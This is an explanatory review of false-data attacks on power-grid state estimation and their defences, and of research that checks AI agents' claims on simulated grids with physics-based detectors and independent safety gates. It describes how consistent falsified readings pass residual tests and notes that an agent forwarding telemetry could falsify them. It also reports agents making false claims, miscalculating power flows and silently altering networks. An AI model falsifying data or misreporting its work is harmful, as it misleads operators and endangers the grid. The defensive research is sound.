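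In the three-bus grid, suppose the operator can trust the meters on the two lines from bus 1, which read 0.4 and 0.6. The flow from bus 2 to bus 3 must then be 0.2, and the injection at bus 1 must be 1.0. If either or both of the other meters report different values, they leave a residual, although noise still hides small errors. In this grid, trusting any two of the four meters is enough.

The estimation software also has to know which meters are trusted, so that it never discards their readings. Suppose the other two meters read 0.3 and 1.1, each 0.1 too high. J is 66.7, so the alarm sounds, but the largest normalised residual, 8.2, belongs to the trusted meter on the line from 1 to 3. The usual rule would discard that meter's reading. The remaining three readings agree exactly, so the false values would become the estimate.

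The number of meters to protect equals the number of unknown angles. Dán and Sandberg put this at 13 of the 54 meters on the 14-bus grid, and the same rule gives 117 of the 490 on the 118-bus grid. Protecting all the meters at a substation together reduces the number of sites. Four substations were enough on the smaller grid, and 34 to 37 on the larger one, depending on the selection method.

Which substations are protected matters as much as how many. Every unprotected substation must be next to a protected one, but one set of four protected substations on the 14-bus grid met this condition and still left room for false data. Protected flow meters determine the voltage angle differences between each protected substation and its neighbours. If two of these groups share no substation, an attacker can still falsify the angle difference between them.

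Protecting only some substations helps fairly little. On the 118-bus grid, the number of substations an attacker would have to compromise together remained small until protection was almost complete. Protecting individual meters improves security more steadily, and a utility that protects them in the order Dán and Sandberg propose reaches complete protection at no extra cost.

Protection in these studies mostly means encryption, which Dán and Sandberg described in 2010 as costly to install and available on few meters. Encryption stops someone from altering a reading on its way to the control centre, but it does not help if the reading is already false when it is encrypted. It also does not protect the model of the grid, so an out-of-date line status can still make a correct reading look false.

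### Phasor measurements

Bobba and colleagues also considered verifying some of the state variables independently. A phasor measurement unit can do this because it directly measures the voltage angle at a bus, which the estimator would otherwise calculate from power flows. The units synchronise their clocks by satellite, so angles measured hundreds of kilometres apart can be compared. Each unit sends 30 to 60 readings per second, far more than an ordinary meter.

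In the three-bus grid, units at all three buses would show that the angles at buses 2 and 3 are 0.4 and 0.6 radians behind bus 1. With reactances of 1, those differences equal the flows. On a larger grid, a unit that also measures the current on every attached line determines the voltages at the neighbouring buses, provided the line parameters are correct. Units at 32 buses could then cover the 118-bus grid, since Dán and Sandberg found that 32 is the smallest number of substations that can be chosen so that every other substation is next to a chosen one. Because the units share a clock, they also give the angle between neighbourhoods, which protected flow meters leave undetermined. Even a few units are useful, and Liu and colleagues cite work that places them so that critical measurements have a backup.

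The defence depends on accurate clocks and on a separate path for the phasor data. *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues, 2024) warns that such upgrades can be expensive and that phasor units may be vulnerable to false satellite signals. On a 60-hertz grid, a clock error of 0.1 milliseconds shifts the measured angle by 0.038 radians. In the three-bus grid, that would look like a flow error of 0.038, nearly four times the ordinary meters' standard deviation. If the phasor data travels through the same equipment as the other readings, it provides no independent check on anyone who controls that equipment.

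### Changing the grid so that old knowledge goes stale

Another group of defences tries to keep the falsifier from getting an accurate H. Bi and Zhang (2014) proposed keeping exact line reactances secret as an alternative to securing meters. Moving-target defence changes the reactances, using devices on transmission lines called D-FACTS, which utilities install mainly to control power flows. The control centre updates its model after each change, so false readings calculated from the old reactances may no longer fit the model. The idea is related to the hidden test signals that engineers use against replay.

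Changing a line's reactance exposes false data only through the component equations. The false data that show buses 2 and 3 each drawing 0.5 alter the readings by +0.1 on the line from 1 to 2, −0.1 on the line from 1 to 3 and −0.2 on the line from 2 to 3. The balance at bus 1 holds whatever the reactances are. If the operator raises the reactance of the line from 1 to 3 by 20%, the same alterations produce an error of 0.02 in the loop check. Noise alone gives that check a standard deviation of about 0.019, so the error would usually go unnoticed. A 50% increase produces an error of 0.05, about 2.4 standard deviations. If the false data left the reading on that line unaltered, changing its reactance would reveal nothing.

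This is why the choice of lines matters. Early proposals changed reactances at random, but Lakshminarayana and Yau (2018), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids*, showed that random changes cannot guarantee effective detection and that effective changes can add noticeably to operating costs. Lakshminarayana and colleagues add that even if a scheme gives every falsification some chance of being detected, that chance may be small when the readings are noisy.

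The 2024 survey calls higher power losses and generation costs unavoidable with moving target defence, and mentions possible voltage stability problems. *Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks* (2019) cites earlier work on the 14-bus grid in which changing five lines by up to 20% cut losses from 3.51 to 3.35 megawatts, and in which nearly 10,000 combinations of changes kept losses within 1%. Both can be true because a grid already running at its cheapest settings can only become more expensive, while one with unused controls may improve. However, changes small enough to add little cost are less likely to expose false readings.

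*Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) tries to reduce this cost with a generative model. The model learns from many good solutions to the optimisation problem, then proposes several sets of reactance changes for the current demand. In the simulations, a fifth of the lines had D-FACTS devices, each of which could change its line's reactance by up to 50%.

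| Test grid | Method | Falsifications detected | Added generation cost per hour | Time to compute one set of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 buses | Lakshminarayana and Yau | 95.7% | $5,300 | 19.5 s |
| 118 buses | Xiao and Weng | 98.5% | $1,700 | 0.6 s |
| 300 buses | Lakshminarayana and Yau | 94.1% | $18,600 | 96.4 s |
| 300 buses | Xiao and Weng | 97.3% | $5,400 | 1.4 s |

Even the lower figure for the 118-bus grid would come to about $15 million over a year of continuous use. The detection rates are based on a false-alarm rate of 5%, or about 14 false alarms a day at one run every five minutes. The falsifications in the test were large, shifting each voltage and angle by between a tenth and the whole of its normal range, so the detection rates would probably be lower for a small, local falsification. On the 118-bus grid, about 6% of the model's proposals had no workable power flow,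 so an operator would have to screen the proposals before using them.

The defence also weakens over time, because readings taken after a change contain information about the new settings. When Xiao and Weng gave a simulated attacker more of these readings, detection fell. It fell fastest with the older method, which tends to choose similar settings when demand is similar, and much more slowly when the operator picked at random from five proposals. Moving-target defence therefore has to change the settings faster than an attacker can learn them. Xiao and Weng cite an analysis suggesting that hourly changes may be frequent enough.

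A different version changes the labels on the data rather than the lines. In *ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026), the computer that collects phasor readings shuffles the sensors' identities before sending the data on, and the control centre restores them with a shared secret. Someone who alters the data in transit cannot tell which sensor each value belongs to, so when the control centre restores the order, the false values are attached to the wrong sensors and are no longer consistent with each other. Every three seconds, a learning algorithm decides how many sensors to shuffle and which ones. In simulations on grids of 14, 57 and 118 buses, the method detected more than 93% of falsifications designed to pass the residual tests, and fewer than 3% went unnoticed.

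Shuffling requires no extra generation, and the average shuffle took less than 18 milliseconds on a hardware test bench. It assumes that the secret does not leak. If the secret leaks while only a few sensors are shuffled, more falsifications can succeed than with no defence. To limit the damage, ROAM restores some sensors' readings by predicting them instead of using the secret. Shuffling cannot help with readings that are already false when they reach the collecting computer, since the control centre would restore them along with the rest.

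### How realistic the threat is

Liu and colleagues concluded in 2011 that practical constraints strictly limit such falsification and that it does "not pose immediate threats to our power grids". A year earlier, Teixeira and colleagues had reached a less reassuring view after testing commercial control-centre software on their virtual grid. They tried to falsify the flow on a line rated at 260 megawatts. When they changed only that reading, the software missed errors of up to 20 megawatts but detected and removed those above 30. When they changed related readings consistently, the software raised no bad-data alarm for errors of up to 150 megawatts, even though they had used a simplified linear model and the software solved the nonlinear equations. At 200 megawatts the estimator failed to find a solution.

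The false data raised the number of warnings from contingency analysis from 2 to 10 at 100 megawatts and to 27 at 150. Teixeira and colleagues worried that these warnings could lead an operator to take unneeded corrective action, and concluded that utilities should take the scenario seriously. A sudden run of warnings might equally make an operator suspicious. The researchers changed the readings directly in the database, so the experiment did not measure how hard it would be for an attacker to gain that access.

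They also conceded that an attacker with so much knowledge and access could probably do more damage in other ways, which is perhaps the best reason to doubt that outsiders would choose this method. However, Xiao and Weng point out in both their papers that utilities increasingly send grid data to outside analytics services, which makes it harder to assume that only the control centre knows the network.

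None of these studies reports a case of coordinated falsification against the state estimator of a working grid. They cite other kinds of incidents as evidence that the danger is real. Haider and colleagues mention Stuxnet, the Dragonfly intrusions and the 2017 Triton attack on industrial safety systems. Lakshminarayana and colleagues mention the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, which intruders carried out after spending months gathering operational details. That suggests some attackers have the patience to learn a network, but these intruders used their access to open circuit breakers, not to mislead an estimator. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence of safety, because a successful falsification would set off no bad-data alarm, and investigators could discover it only from its physical effects or from records outside the falsifier's control.

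The argument that an attacker would find an easier way applies mainly to outsiders, who must obtain the network model and then gain control of readings from several substations. A software agent that already holds the model and forwards the telemetry would need to do neither.

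## AI agents on a simulated grid: checking their claims against physics

An AI agent can put false values into a control system without any attacker. Bahi and Masrur simulated a feeder, the local network that carries power from a substation to customers. The feeder's meters are accurate apart from ordinary noise, and the false values come from the agents. Bahi and Masrur's software, GridAnchor, checks every value the agents state before the equipment acts on it. It uses the same physics as a bad-data test, but no instrument measures most of the values it checks.

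### A feeder run by three agents

The feeder comes from SimBench, a public collection of test grids. It has 97 buses at 20 kilovolts, 96 loads with a combined peak of 10.6 megawatts, and 45.7 megawatts of wind, solar and other generation that the operator can turn down. Because generation can far exceed demand, voltages tend to rise too high. Without control, at least one bus goes outside the permitted range of 5% above or below nominal voltage in 31% of the 15-minute steps in a year. Batteries in six zones can absorb some of the surplus.

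At every step, the forecaster predicts the load and renewable output at each bus, and the estimator uses these predictions to estimate the voltages. Both are small neural networks, and the dispatcher is a very small language model. Its prompt lists each zone's battery charge, forecasts, highest estimated voltage and previous settings. It outputs a battery setting for each zone and the share of renewable output to curtail (switch off), followed by two figures that summarise the action, including the total curtailment. Bahi and Masrur trained the dispatcher from scratch to imitate an optimising controller that is given the true state of the feeder.

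The substation has meters for power and voltage, 16 of the buses have voltage meters, and the batteries report their charge. Even perfect readings from these instruments could not determine the 96 separate loads, so they would leave much of the feeder's state unknown.

### What counts as a false claim

A claim about a load, an output or a voltage counts as false if it differs from the true value in the simulator by more than a set tolerance. A message from the dispatcher also counts as false if its action exceeds a device's limits or would push a voltage out of the allowed band, if its summary figures do not match the action, or if the software cannot parse it.

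At the chosen tolerance, 0.46% of the forecaster's load claims are false. Halving the tolerance raises the share to 3.3%, and doubling it lowers the share to 0.016%.

Bahi and Masrur sort the errors into eight types, including slips of unit or scale, old messages resent as current, slow drifts from the true value, and summary figures that misdescribe the action. Because false claims are rare in normal operation, Bahi and Masrur injected errors of all eight types. Each injected episode corrupts one agent's messages for one to four steps, and downstream agents use the corrupted values. They reran the downstream agents with the true inputs to find out which later errors the false input caused.

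### Three ways to compare a claim with physics

One residual comes from the power balance of the whole feeder. The power arriving through the substation must equal demand plus losses, minus local generation, adjusted for battery charging or discharging. If the forecaster claims 8 megawatts of load and 5 of generation while the batteries are idle, the substation should be supplying 3 megawatts plus losses. If a scaling error changes the generation figure from 5 megawatts to 0.5, the claims imply a supply of about 7.5 megawatts, while the substation meter still shows about 3.

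A second residual compares each claimed voltage with the voltage that a linear model of the grid predicts from the power at every bus. The model is built from component equations.

The third check compares the effect the dispatcher claims for its action with the effect the action would have. If the dispatcher curtails a tenth of 10 megawatts in one zone and a fifth of 5 megawatts in another, the total is 2 megawatts, and a stated total of 3 is false. This check is arithmetic on the agents' own numbers and needs no extra meter. GridAnchor also compares each claim with the last accepted value of the same quantity.

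GridAnchor uses a neural network with 156,000 parameters to give every claim a suspicion score based on all the residuals together, instead of putting a threshold on each residual. The network learned from errors injected on other days of the same simulated year, so the scores depend on both the physical equations and the kinds of errors in the training data.

### How clean data set the false-alarm rate

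A suspicion score has no natural unit, so Bahi and Masrur used 39 calibration days to measure how high correct claims normally score. For each new claim, GridAnchor calculates what share of those correct claims scored at least as high. If 19 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, the share is 20 in 1,000, or 2%, because the new claim is counted too. If GridAnchor flags every claim with a share of 5% or less, it will flag about 5% of correct claims.

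This method, called conformal calibration, requires new correct claims to resemble those in the calibration data, but the errors need not follow a bell curve. On test steps with no injected error, the false-alarm rate was 1.17% when set for 1%, 5.07% when set for 5% and 9.96% when set for 10%. A chi-square threshold set for 5% gave a rate of 0.9%, because the noise did not follow the distribution on which that threshold is based. Each kind of claim needs its own calibration. When the scores were pooled, the average false-alarm rate was still right, but the rates for individual kinds of claim ranged from 0.6% to 26%.

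The promised false-alarm rate does not hold when a step contains a false claim. At the 5% setting, GridAnchor flagged nearly 17% of the correct claims in such steps. As in least-squares estimation, one false value enlarges the residuals of neighbouring correct values.

The agents make roughly 300 claims per 15-minute step, so wrongly flagging 5% of correct claims would produce about 15 false flags per step. GridAnchor therefore applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which demands stronger evidence when only a few claims look suspicious. Even so, it raised a false alarm in about 11% of the steps without injected errors, or roughly ten times a day. In steps where it flagged anything, an average of 85% of the flagged claims were correct and had been flagged by mistake. It was better at identifying the agent at fault, naming the right one in 82% of the steps with an injected error, compared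 with 65% for blaming the first flagged agent in the chain.

### How well it detected injected errors

Bahi and Masrur's main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are false, and recall is the share of false messages that the detector flags. A looser threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. The score is the average precision over all levels of recall, so a perfect detector scores 1. A detector that ranked messages at random would score about 0.037, because 3.7% of the test messages were false.

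The study compared GridAnchor with six other detectors. One is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns what normal messages look like. Another, self-consistency, recomputes each message with five separately trained forecasters, five estimators and five samples from the dispatcher, then looks for disagreement. A third, the classical bad-data test, treats the agents' claims as meter readings.

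| Detector | All messages | Forecasts | Voltage estimates | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridAnchor | 0.846 | 0.856 | 0.967 | 0.905 |
| Autoencoder | 0.837 | 0.889 | 0.940 | 0.672 |
| Self-consistency | 0.830 | 0.986 | 0.912 | 0.689 |
| Self-consistency, knowing the tolerances | 0.874 | 0.956 | 0.826 | 0.705 |
| Plausibility rules | 0.742 | 0.673 | 0.839 | 0.739 |
| Classical bad-data test | 0.576 | 0.357 | 0.874 | 0.605 |

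Overall, the difference between GridAnchor and the autoencoder is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.014 to 0.032). GridAnchor also had an advantage because it learned from labels that reflect the tolerances, while the six rivals had no information about how large a change had to be to count as false. When Bahi and Masrur gave self-consistency the same information, its score rose to 0.874, but that lead is not statistically significant either.

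The physical checks helped most with voltage estimates and actions, which the power flow equations tie closely to other quantities. Resampling the dispatcher helps little when its input is false, because every sample repeats the error. When Bahi and Masrur retrained the network without the residuals, in a single run, its overall score fell from 0.875 to 0.773.

Removing another 20% of the meter readings barely changed the result. Bahi and Masrur explain that most of the residuals compare the claims mainly with one another, through the grid model, and do not use these meters. False claims that are consistent with one another therefore have little effect on the residuals.

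An old message sent again can pass a physics check because its values were all true a short time ago and agree with one another. GridAnchor scored only 0.224 on this type. It scored 0.438 on drifts, whose residuals are no larger than those of ordinary errors, but that figure depended heavily on chance in training, with individual runs ranging from 0.116 to 0.902. When Bahi and Masrur left drifts out of the training data, the score in one run fell from 0.902 to 0.237. For six of the eight types, leaving the type out changed the score by less than 0.05, so the network recognises most errors it has never seen, provided they violate physical laws.

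### The errors the agents made by themselves

The scores above leave out errors that the agents made without any injection. The estimator made none. The dispatcher produced a false message in 0.38% of steps, usually by stating a total curtailment that did not match its own action. GridAnchor caught all 18 of these false totals, but this is weak evidence about harder cases because the sample is small and the check only involves adding up figures.

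The forecaster made errors far more often, with at least one false load claim in 17.3% of its messages, or more than 800 messages over the 52 test days. GridAnchor flagged only 26.9% of the false load claims. When Bahi and Masrur counted the agents' natural errors as well as the injected ones, GridAnchor's overall score fell to 0.457, slightly below the autoencoder's 0.489.

The substation balance shows why these errors are hard to detect. At peak demand the average load is about 0.11 megawatts, so a 20% error in one forecast changes the total by about 0.02 megawatts. The substation meter's 0.5% error is about 0.05 megawatts on a flow of 10.6 megawatts, more than twice the change it would need to detect. The false forecast is also close to being a critical measurement, since almost nothing else on the feeder depends on it.

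Self-consistency did no better here and caught 19.4%. It had scored 0.986 on injected errors because Bahi and Masrur corrupted one message and left the recomputed ones clean. When the forecaster itself is wrong, five models trained on the same data tend to be wrong in the same way, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, ran into the same limit in a different setting. They propose that an AI agent should report a number only if a trusted tool computed it and a separate check approved it. A solver can compute power flows, but they had no solver to use when they had language models predict the output of wind turbines. The check could only confirm that the reply contained 288 values, each between zero and the turbine's maximum of 1,500 kilowatts, so a wrong forecast within that range would pass.

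This gap matters because utilities already use AI for forecasting, as well as for deciding which maintenance to do first (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*). One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done, so comparing forecasts with actual demand later might not show where an error came from.

### What happened when the agents controlled the feeder

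When GridAnchor flags a forecast, it substitutes the last value that passed and runs the estimator again. It replaces voltages that still look wrong with its own reconstructions, then queries the dispatcher again with the corrected inputs. If the new action also fails, an optimiser makes the smallest change to it that keeps all predicted voltages inside the band, with a safety margin of about 0.7% of the nominal voltage. One complete check takes about 9 milliseconds.

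Bahi and Masrur ran three simulations of the feeder, each covering 16 days with about 126 injected episodes. They gave the other detectors nearly the same repair procedure. They also tested a safety filter that adjusts every action to fit the voltage limits without trying to detect errors.

| Protection | Bus-steps outside the voltage band | False actions carried out per run | Energy curtailed (MWh) |
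|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0700% | 37.7 | 30.1 |
| Autoencoder | 0.0119% | 6.3 | 38.8 |
| Self-consistency | 0.0009% | 0.3 | 40.1 |
| Classical bad-data test | 0.0002% | 0 | 32.2 |
| Safety filter, no detection | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| GridAnchor | 0 | 0 | 32.7 |
| Controller that knows the true state | 0 | 0 | 30.0 |

A bus-step is one bus during one 15-minute step, so 0.07% is about 100 violations per run. The worst occurred when the dispatcher made an error of scale, which raised seven buses to as much as 6.7% above nominal voltage. With GridAnchor, the highest voltage at the same step was 4.3% above nominal. The improvement over no protection is statistically significant.

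The classical test did almost as well as GridAnchor in control despite its much lower detection score. Its violation rate of 0.0002% corresponds to about one violation across all three runs. The autoencoder, the strongest of the six rivals at detection, let several false actions through. Errors large enough to endanger a voltage are probably also the easiest to detect, and the repair step probably prevents many of the remaining violations. When Bahi and Masrur removed the repair step's safety margin in one run, violations returned at a rate of 0.0141%.

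The safety filter prevented every voltage violation without detecting anything. Over the 16 days, however, GridAnchor curtailed about 17 megawatt-hours less renewable energy than the filter and lowered operating costs from about €52,600 to €45,100. It could also identify the failed agent for the operator. On this feeder, detection was therefore useful mainly for saving money and diagnosing failures.

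The repair still depends on a good estimate of the present voltages. Bahi and Masrur first set the margin using clean estimates, and it covered the actual error in only a third of the repaired steps. Nearly all of that error came from the voltage estimate rather than the linear model. They warn that operators would have to recalibrate the margin after any change to the network, the meters or the agents. On a second feeder with 122 buses, GridAnchor scored 0.719 without retraining and 0.788 with it, while self-consistency scored 0.783.

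The whole experiment was simulated, and the same feeder model produced both the data and the labels. The injected errors may not resemble real ones. The dispatcher has only 0.83 million parameters and a vocabulary of 31 symbols, so its failures are weak evidence of how a general-purpose language model would fail. At least one of the injected error types does occur in larger models. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tested such models on engineering tasks and found a fault current reported a thousand times too small and battery schedules that broke the limits on stored energy.

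### General-purpose models with and without a solver

Rojas and colleagues measured how far large models' answers depart from the conservation laws. They gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 the data for four standard test grids and asked for the complete power flow solution. Each model wrote the numbers directly from the prompt in one version, and could call a conventional power-flow solver in the other, which they call PFAgent. They changed the loads and generator settings at random to create 40 variants of each grid, which made it harder to answer from memory.

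For each bus, they took the power injected there and subtracted the flows that the model reported on the attached lines. By Kirchhoff's current law the result should be zero. This is the average size of the gap, in megawatts per bus, when the models worked alone:

| Test grid | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 8.6 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 30 buses | 12.2 | 9.1 | 8.6 |
| 57 buses | 38.6 | 33.7 | 44.4 |
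| 118 buses | 95.2 | 60.7 | 83.1 |

With the solver, the gap was below a millionth of a megawatt on every grid when Rojas and colleagues calculated it from the solver's full output. It is about a thousandth of a megawatt when calculated from the rounded numbers in the agent's answer, which is still negligible.

The models' voltages looked much more accurate than their flows. On the 118-bus grid, the voltages were off by an average of less than 1% of nominal, and the flows by an average of 54 to 99 megawatts. Voltages on a healthy grid all lie close to nominal, so even a guess will be nearly right. Someone who checked only the voltages would probably accept the answer. Adding up the flows at a few buses would show that it was wrong, without requiring a solver or the correct solution.

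These results show that long calculations written out as text are unreliable, but they do not show that the models lack the engineering knowledge. Newer models have since replaced all three. Trashchenkov tested GPT-5.5 as an agent that could write and run its own code. It gave acceptable solutions to 40 of 41 published tasks and to all 41 newly generated ones, though these involved only small networks and short time series.

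Access to a solver also helped when Rojas and colleagues asked a model to repair faulty grids. An agent that could simulate its changes and try again fixed 17 of 39 cases and cut total limit violations from 497 to 237. The same model, with one attempt and no simulation, fixed 3 and left 475 violations. The researchers judged success by running the solver on the altered grid, so an agent's claim to have solved the problem did not count. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) also tests agents' claims independently, using engineering checks that the agents cannot see.

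### A balanced answer to the wrong question

A solver's output satisfies the conservation laws even when the agent has given it the wrong problem. Suppose an engineer asks what happens when a line fails, and the agent disconnects a different line. The solver will still return flows that balance at every bus, so a balance check won't reveal the error. In *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems*, a review from the research institute of China Southern Power Grid, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that code can run correctly and still solve the wrong problem. In *PFAgent*, a paper on an unrelated system with the same name, She, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which general-purpose models silently altered the network they were supposed to study.

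To catch such errors, She and colleagues use test software that loads the same grid, applies the requested changes, computes the results independently and checks that every number matches the agent's to within 0.0001. An unaided language model passed none of 100 multi-step scenarios, because none of the code it wrote ran. The same model passed all 100 when its prompt included relevant pages of the simulator's manual and worked examples.

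Results on a larger set of 164 scenarios show that the grader can also be wrong. The agent initially passed 61%, and nearly all the failures came from code that had the correct meaning but not the form the grading rules required. The researchers added instructions based on these failures and retested the agent on the same scenarios. It passed them all, but because the scenarios were reused, the perfect score shows only that the agent had learned the required form.

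In *AgentiGrid* (2026), agents built on four models simulated grid disturbances. In all 120 sessions, the agents' reported verdict matched the computed checks, which is good evidence of faithful reporting on a fairly simple task. An engineer still has to choose the right study. Meng and colleagues point out that a power flow solution describes a steady state and cannot show whether the grid would remain stable after a disturbance. They also argue that instructions about physics in a prompt cannot replace numerical checks, and that agents should not make operating decisions on the grid.

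A second computation is a useful check only if it is independent of the first. In one of Trashchenkov's tasks, agents had to find the faulty section of a line from fault indicators and customer complaints. Three agents built on different models chose the same section, and the grading program marked them all wrong. The program had an error in its model of the indicators, and its answer contradicted the readings. Trashchenkov's tests had missed the error because the reference solution used the same faulty function, so it always agreed with the grading program. Trashchenkov has since recommended treating any task that every agent fails in the same way as a possible error in the grader, and checks three of the grading programs against answers worked out by hand.

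## When an AI agent and its safety check rely on the same false data

A safety gate is a check outside an agent that approves or rejects a proposed action before equipment carries it out. Like Trashchenkov's reference solution, a gate can agree with what it checks because both share an error. Xia simulated cases where the agent may reason correctly but its telemetry or network records are false, the reverse of Bahi and Masrur's case, and compared the kinds of evidence that could let a gate detect the false data.

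### A request to export more solar power

The simulated feeder is a standard test network with 123 buses, to which Xia added 26 solar systems with a combined capacity of 8.13 megawatts. Solar power flowing into a feeder raises the voltage nearby, so the operator caps how much each system may export. In each test, an agent asks to raise the caps for a group of two to five systems. The request is safe if every voltage on the feeder stays within 5% of nominal afterwards.

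The gate decides using a computer model of the feeder, often called a digital twin. State estimation calculates the present voltages from readings at the substation and a few other points, demand forecasts, and telemetry that the solar systems send through their vendors' cloud services. The model takes its connections, line impedances and device settings from the utility's records. The gate approves a request if the readings pass the chi-square and largest-residual tests and the model predicts safe voltages.

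The simulation kept the true feeder separate from the operator's model, so Xia could corrupt the operator's data without changing the physics, then check whether an approved request really broke the limit. The study used 1,654 requests, about half of them unsafe. All were deliberately close to the limit, with the highest true voltage after the release between 4% and 6.5% above nominal. When the data were sound, the gate approved only 3% of the unsafe requests and rejected only 3% of the safe ones.

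### Why agreement between agent and gate proves little

Suppose the voltage at the end of a street is 4.2% above nominal, but false solar telemetry has lowered the estimate to 3.0%. The release would add 1.5 percentage points, so the agent calculates a result of 4.5% and requests it. The gate repeats the calculation, also gets 4.5% and approves the request. The true voltage rises to 5.7% above nominal. Xia calls this a shared-evidence failure, in which the gate approves an unsafe action because it relies on corrupted data or records.

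The bad-data tests seldom prevent this, because false readings that fit the equations leave no residual, and a feeder has few other readings to compare with the solar telemetry. In the three-bus grid, at least a third of any meter's error appeared in its residual. For a typical solar power reading on Xia's feeder, the share is about 1%, so the reading is nearly a critical measurement. The false telemetry typically raised the chi-square statistic by 0.9, but it would have taken a rise of about 30 to set off the alarm.

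Safety engineers have long known that two checks can fail from a common cause. Xia cites a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which separately written versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) applies the idea to software agents. If an agent misunderstands what a program should do, the tests it writes will confirm the misunderstanding. A second agent may inherit the same mistake if it reads the first one's code or explanations.

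Giving the checker different data helps more than using a different AI model as the checker. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two remedies on simulated software operations, such as restarting a failed job or changing a database's structure. An action went ahead only if it passed two checks, each run by a small language model.

| Second check | Unsafe actions approved |
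|---|---|
| Same model, same data source | 74.2% |
| Different model, same data source | 62.9% |
| Same model, independent data source | 33.3% |
| Different model, independent data source | 22.9% |

These figures are averages over several kinds of fault. When the shared source was out of date, two different models approved 81.7% of unsafe actions, compared with 7.3% when one of them read the independent source.

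An independent source does not help if it is also wrong or if the checker cannot interpret it. When every source was out of date, different models with different sources still approved 41.4% of unsafe actions. In a separate test on questions about financial tables, the independent source did not improve the results. One model rejected every answer, while the other approved 17% of wrong answers when it read a corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one.

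### Recomputing the answer from customer meters

Xia's remedy uses the smart meters at customers' premises and at the solar systems' connection points. Their readings reach the operator through a separate channel, which Xia assumes the falsifier does not control. If the ordinary gate approves a request, the new gate reads four of these meters and adds the predicted voltage rise to each reading. In the example, a meter at the end of the street reads 4.2%, and the new gate uses this reading instead of the false estimate of 3.0%. The release would add 1.5 points, bringing the total to 5.7%, so the new gate rejects the request.

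The gate still needs the model to predict the voltage rise, but the rise depends mainly on the lines and the size of the release, and much less on the present voltage. The gate calculates the size of the release from the caps the operator has set, since those are the operator's own commands and not reports from the solar systems.

The gate reads the meters at the points where the model predicts the requested action will raise voltage the most. If it instead chose the points with the highest estimated voltage, false data that lowered the estimate at a dangerous point would also keep the gate from checking that point. When Xia tried choosing points this way, the share of unsafe requests approved rose from 3.2% to 15%.

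A trial step tests the predicted rise, in case the records behind it are wrong. The gate releases a quarter or half of the requested power and reads the meters again. If half the release should add 0.75 points and a meter shows an increase of 1.2, the model's prediction is probably too low. Any constant error in the meter cancels out because the gate compares two readings from the same instrument. The remaining noise is about 0.14 points, so the gap of 0.45 between the predicted and measured increases is roughly three times the noise.

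The table shows the percentage of unsafe requests that each gate approved under three kinds of corruption. The last column shows the percentage of safe requests that each gate rejected when the data were sound. For false telemetry, Xia counted only the most effective of three versions for each request.

| Gate | All solar telemetry false | Only the requesting group's telemetry false | Wrong phase label | Safe requests rejected |
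|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid model alone | 100 | 97 | 43 | 2 |
| Grid model with bad-data tests | 95 | 39 | 42 | 3 |
| The same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71 | 0 | 13 | 51 |
| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Solar systems asked again | 94 | 35 | 41 | 3 |
| Customer meters compared with the estimate | 58 | 32 | 40 | 4 |
| Customer meters plus predicted rise | 3 | 3 | 28 | 21 |
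| The same, with a trial step | 3 | 3 | 12 | 22 |

When all the solar telemetry was false, the ordinary gate approved 95% of unsafe requests and the independent gate with a trial step approved 3.1%. The test included 147 unsafe requests, and the 95% confidence interval for the 3.1% rate is 1.3% to 7.3%. The ordinary gate approved 83% of the 35 requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than half a percentage point, and the independent gate approved none of them.

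Reading the solar systems' voltages again achieved almost nothing, because the falsifier repeated the false values. A stricter limit helped, but it also blocked most of the safe requests. The customer meters were of limited use when the gate only compared their readings with the estimate. Each meter has a lasting error of about 0.3%, which can hide a discrepancy at a few points, so the gate still approved 58% of unsafe requests.

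The drawback of the independent gate is that it rejected 22% of safe requests. Nearly all of them were very close to the limit, where a meter error can change the result. Without the trial step, the gate rejected 56% of the safe requests within a quarter of a point of the limit, but only about 1% of those more than three quarters of a point away. Xia expects the gate to reject almost nothing farther from the limit, and suggests using it only for requests with a small predicted margin. A rejected request goes to a human operator together with the check it failed.

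When the gate reads more meters, it approves fewer unsafe requests but rejects more safe ones. Going from one meter to sixteen cut approvals of unsafe requests from 19% to 0.2%. It also raised rejections of safe requests from 11% to 37%, because each extra meter is another chance for an error to cross the limit.

The study also leaves timing unresolved. Customer meters take minutes to respond, and Xia simulated only steady conditions. In a test on a working database, Zheng and colleagues changed the data between the last check and the action in 36 episodes. Every gate that relied only on earlier checks, including the one with an independent source, then allowed the same twelve unsafe actions. Software can avoid this by locking the data while it checks and acts, but an operator cannot keep demand and sunshine constant. A real gate would therefore probably need some margin for changes while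 the meters respond.

### The same meters inside the state estimator

An engineer might reasonably ask why the gate does not just give the extra readings to the state estimator, which exists to combine measurements. Xia compared the two methods by tuning each on half the cases to reject 10% of safe requests, then testing it on the other half. With the meters in the estimator, the gate approved 31.9% of unsafe requests under false telemetry. Adding the predicted rise directly to the readings cut this to 8.4%. (Both methods rejected somewhat more safe requests than intended in the test, between 15% and 18%.)

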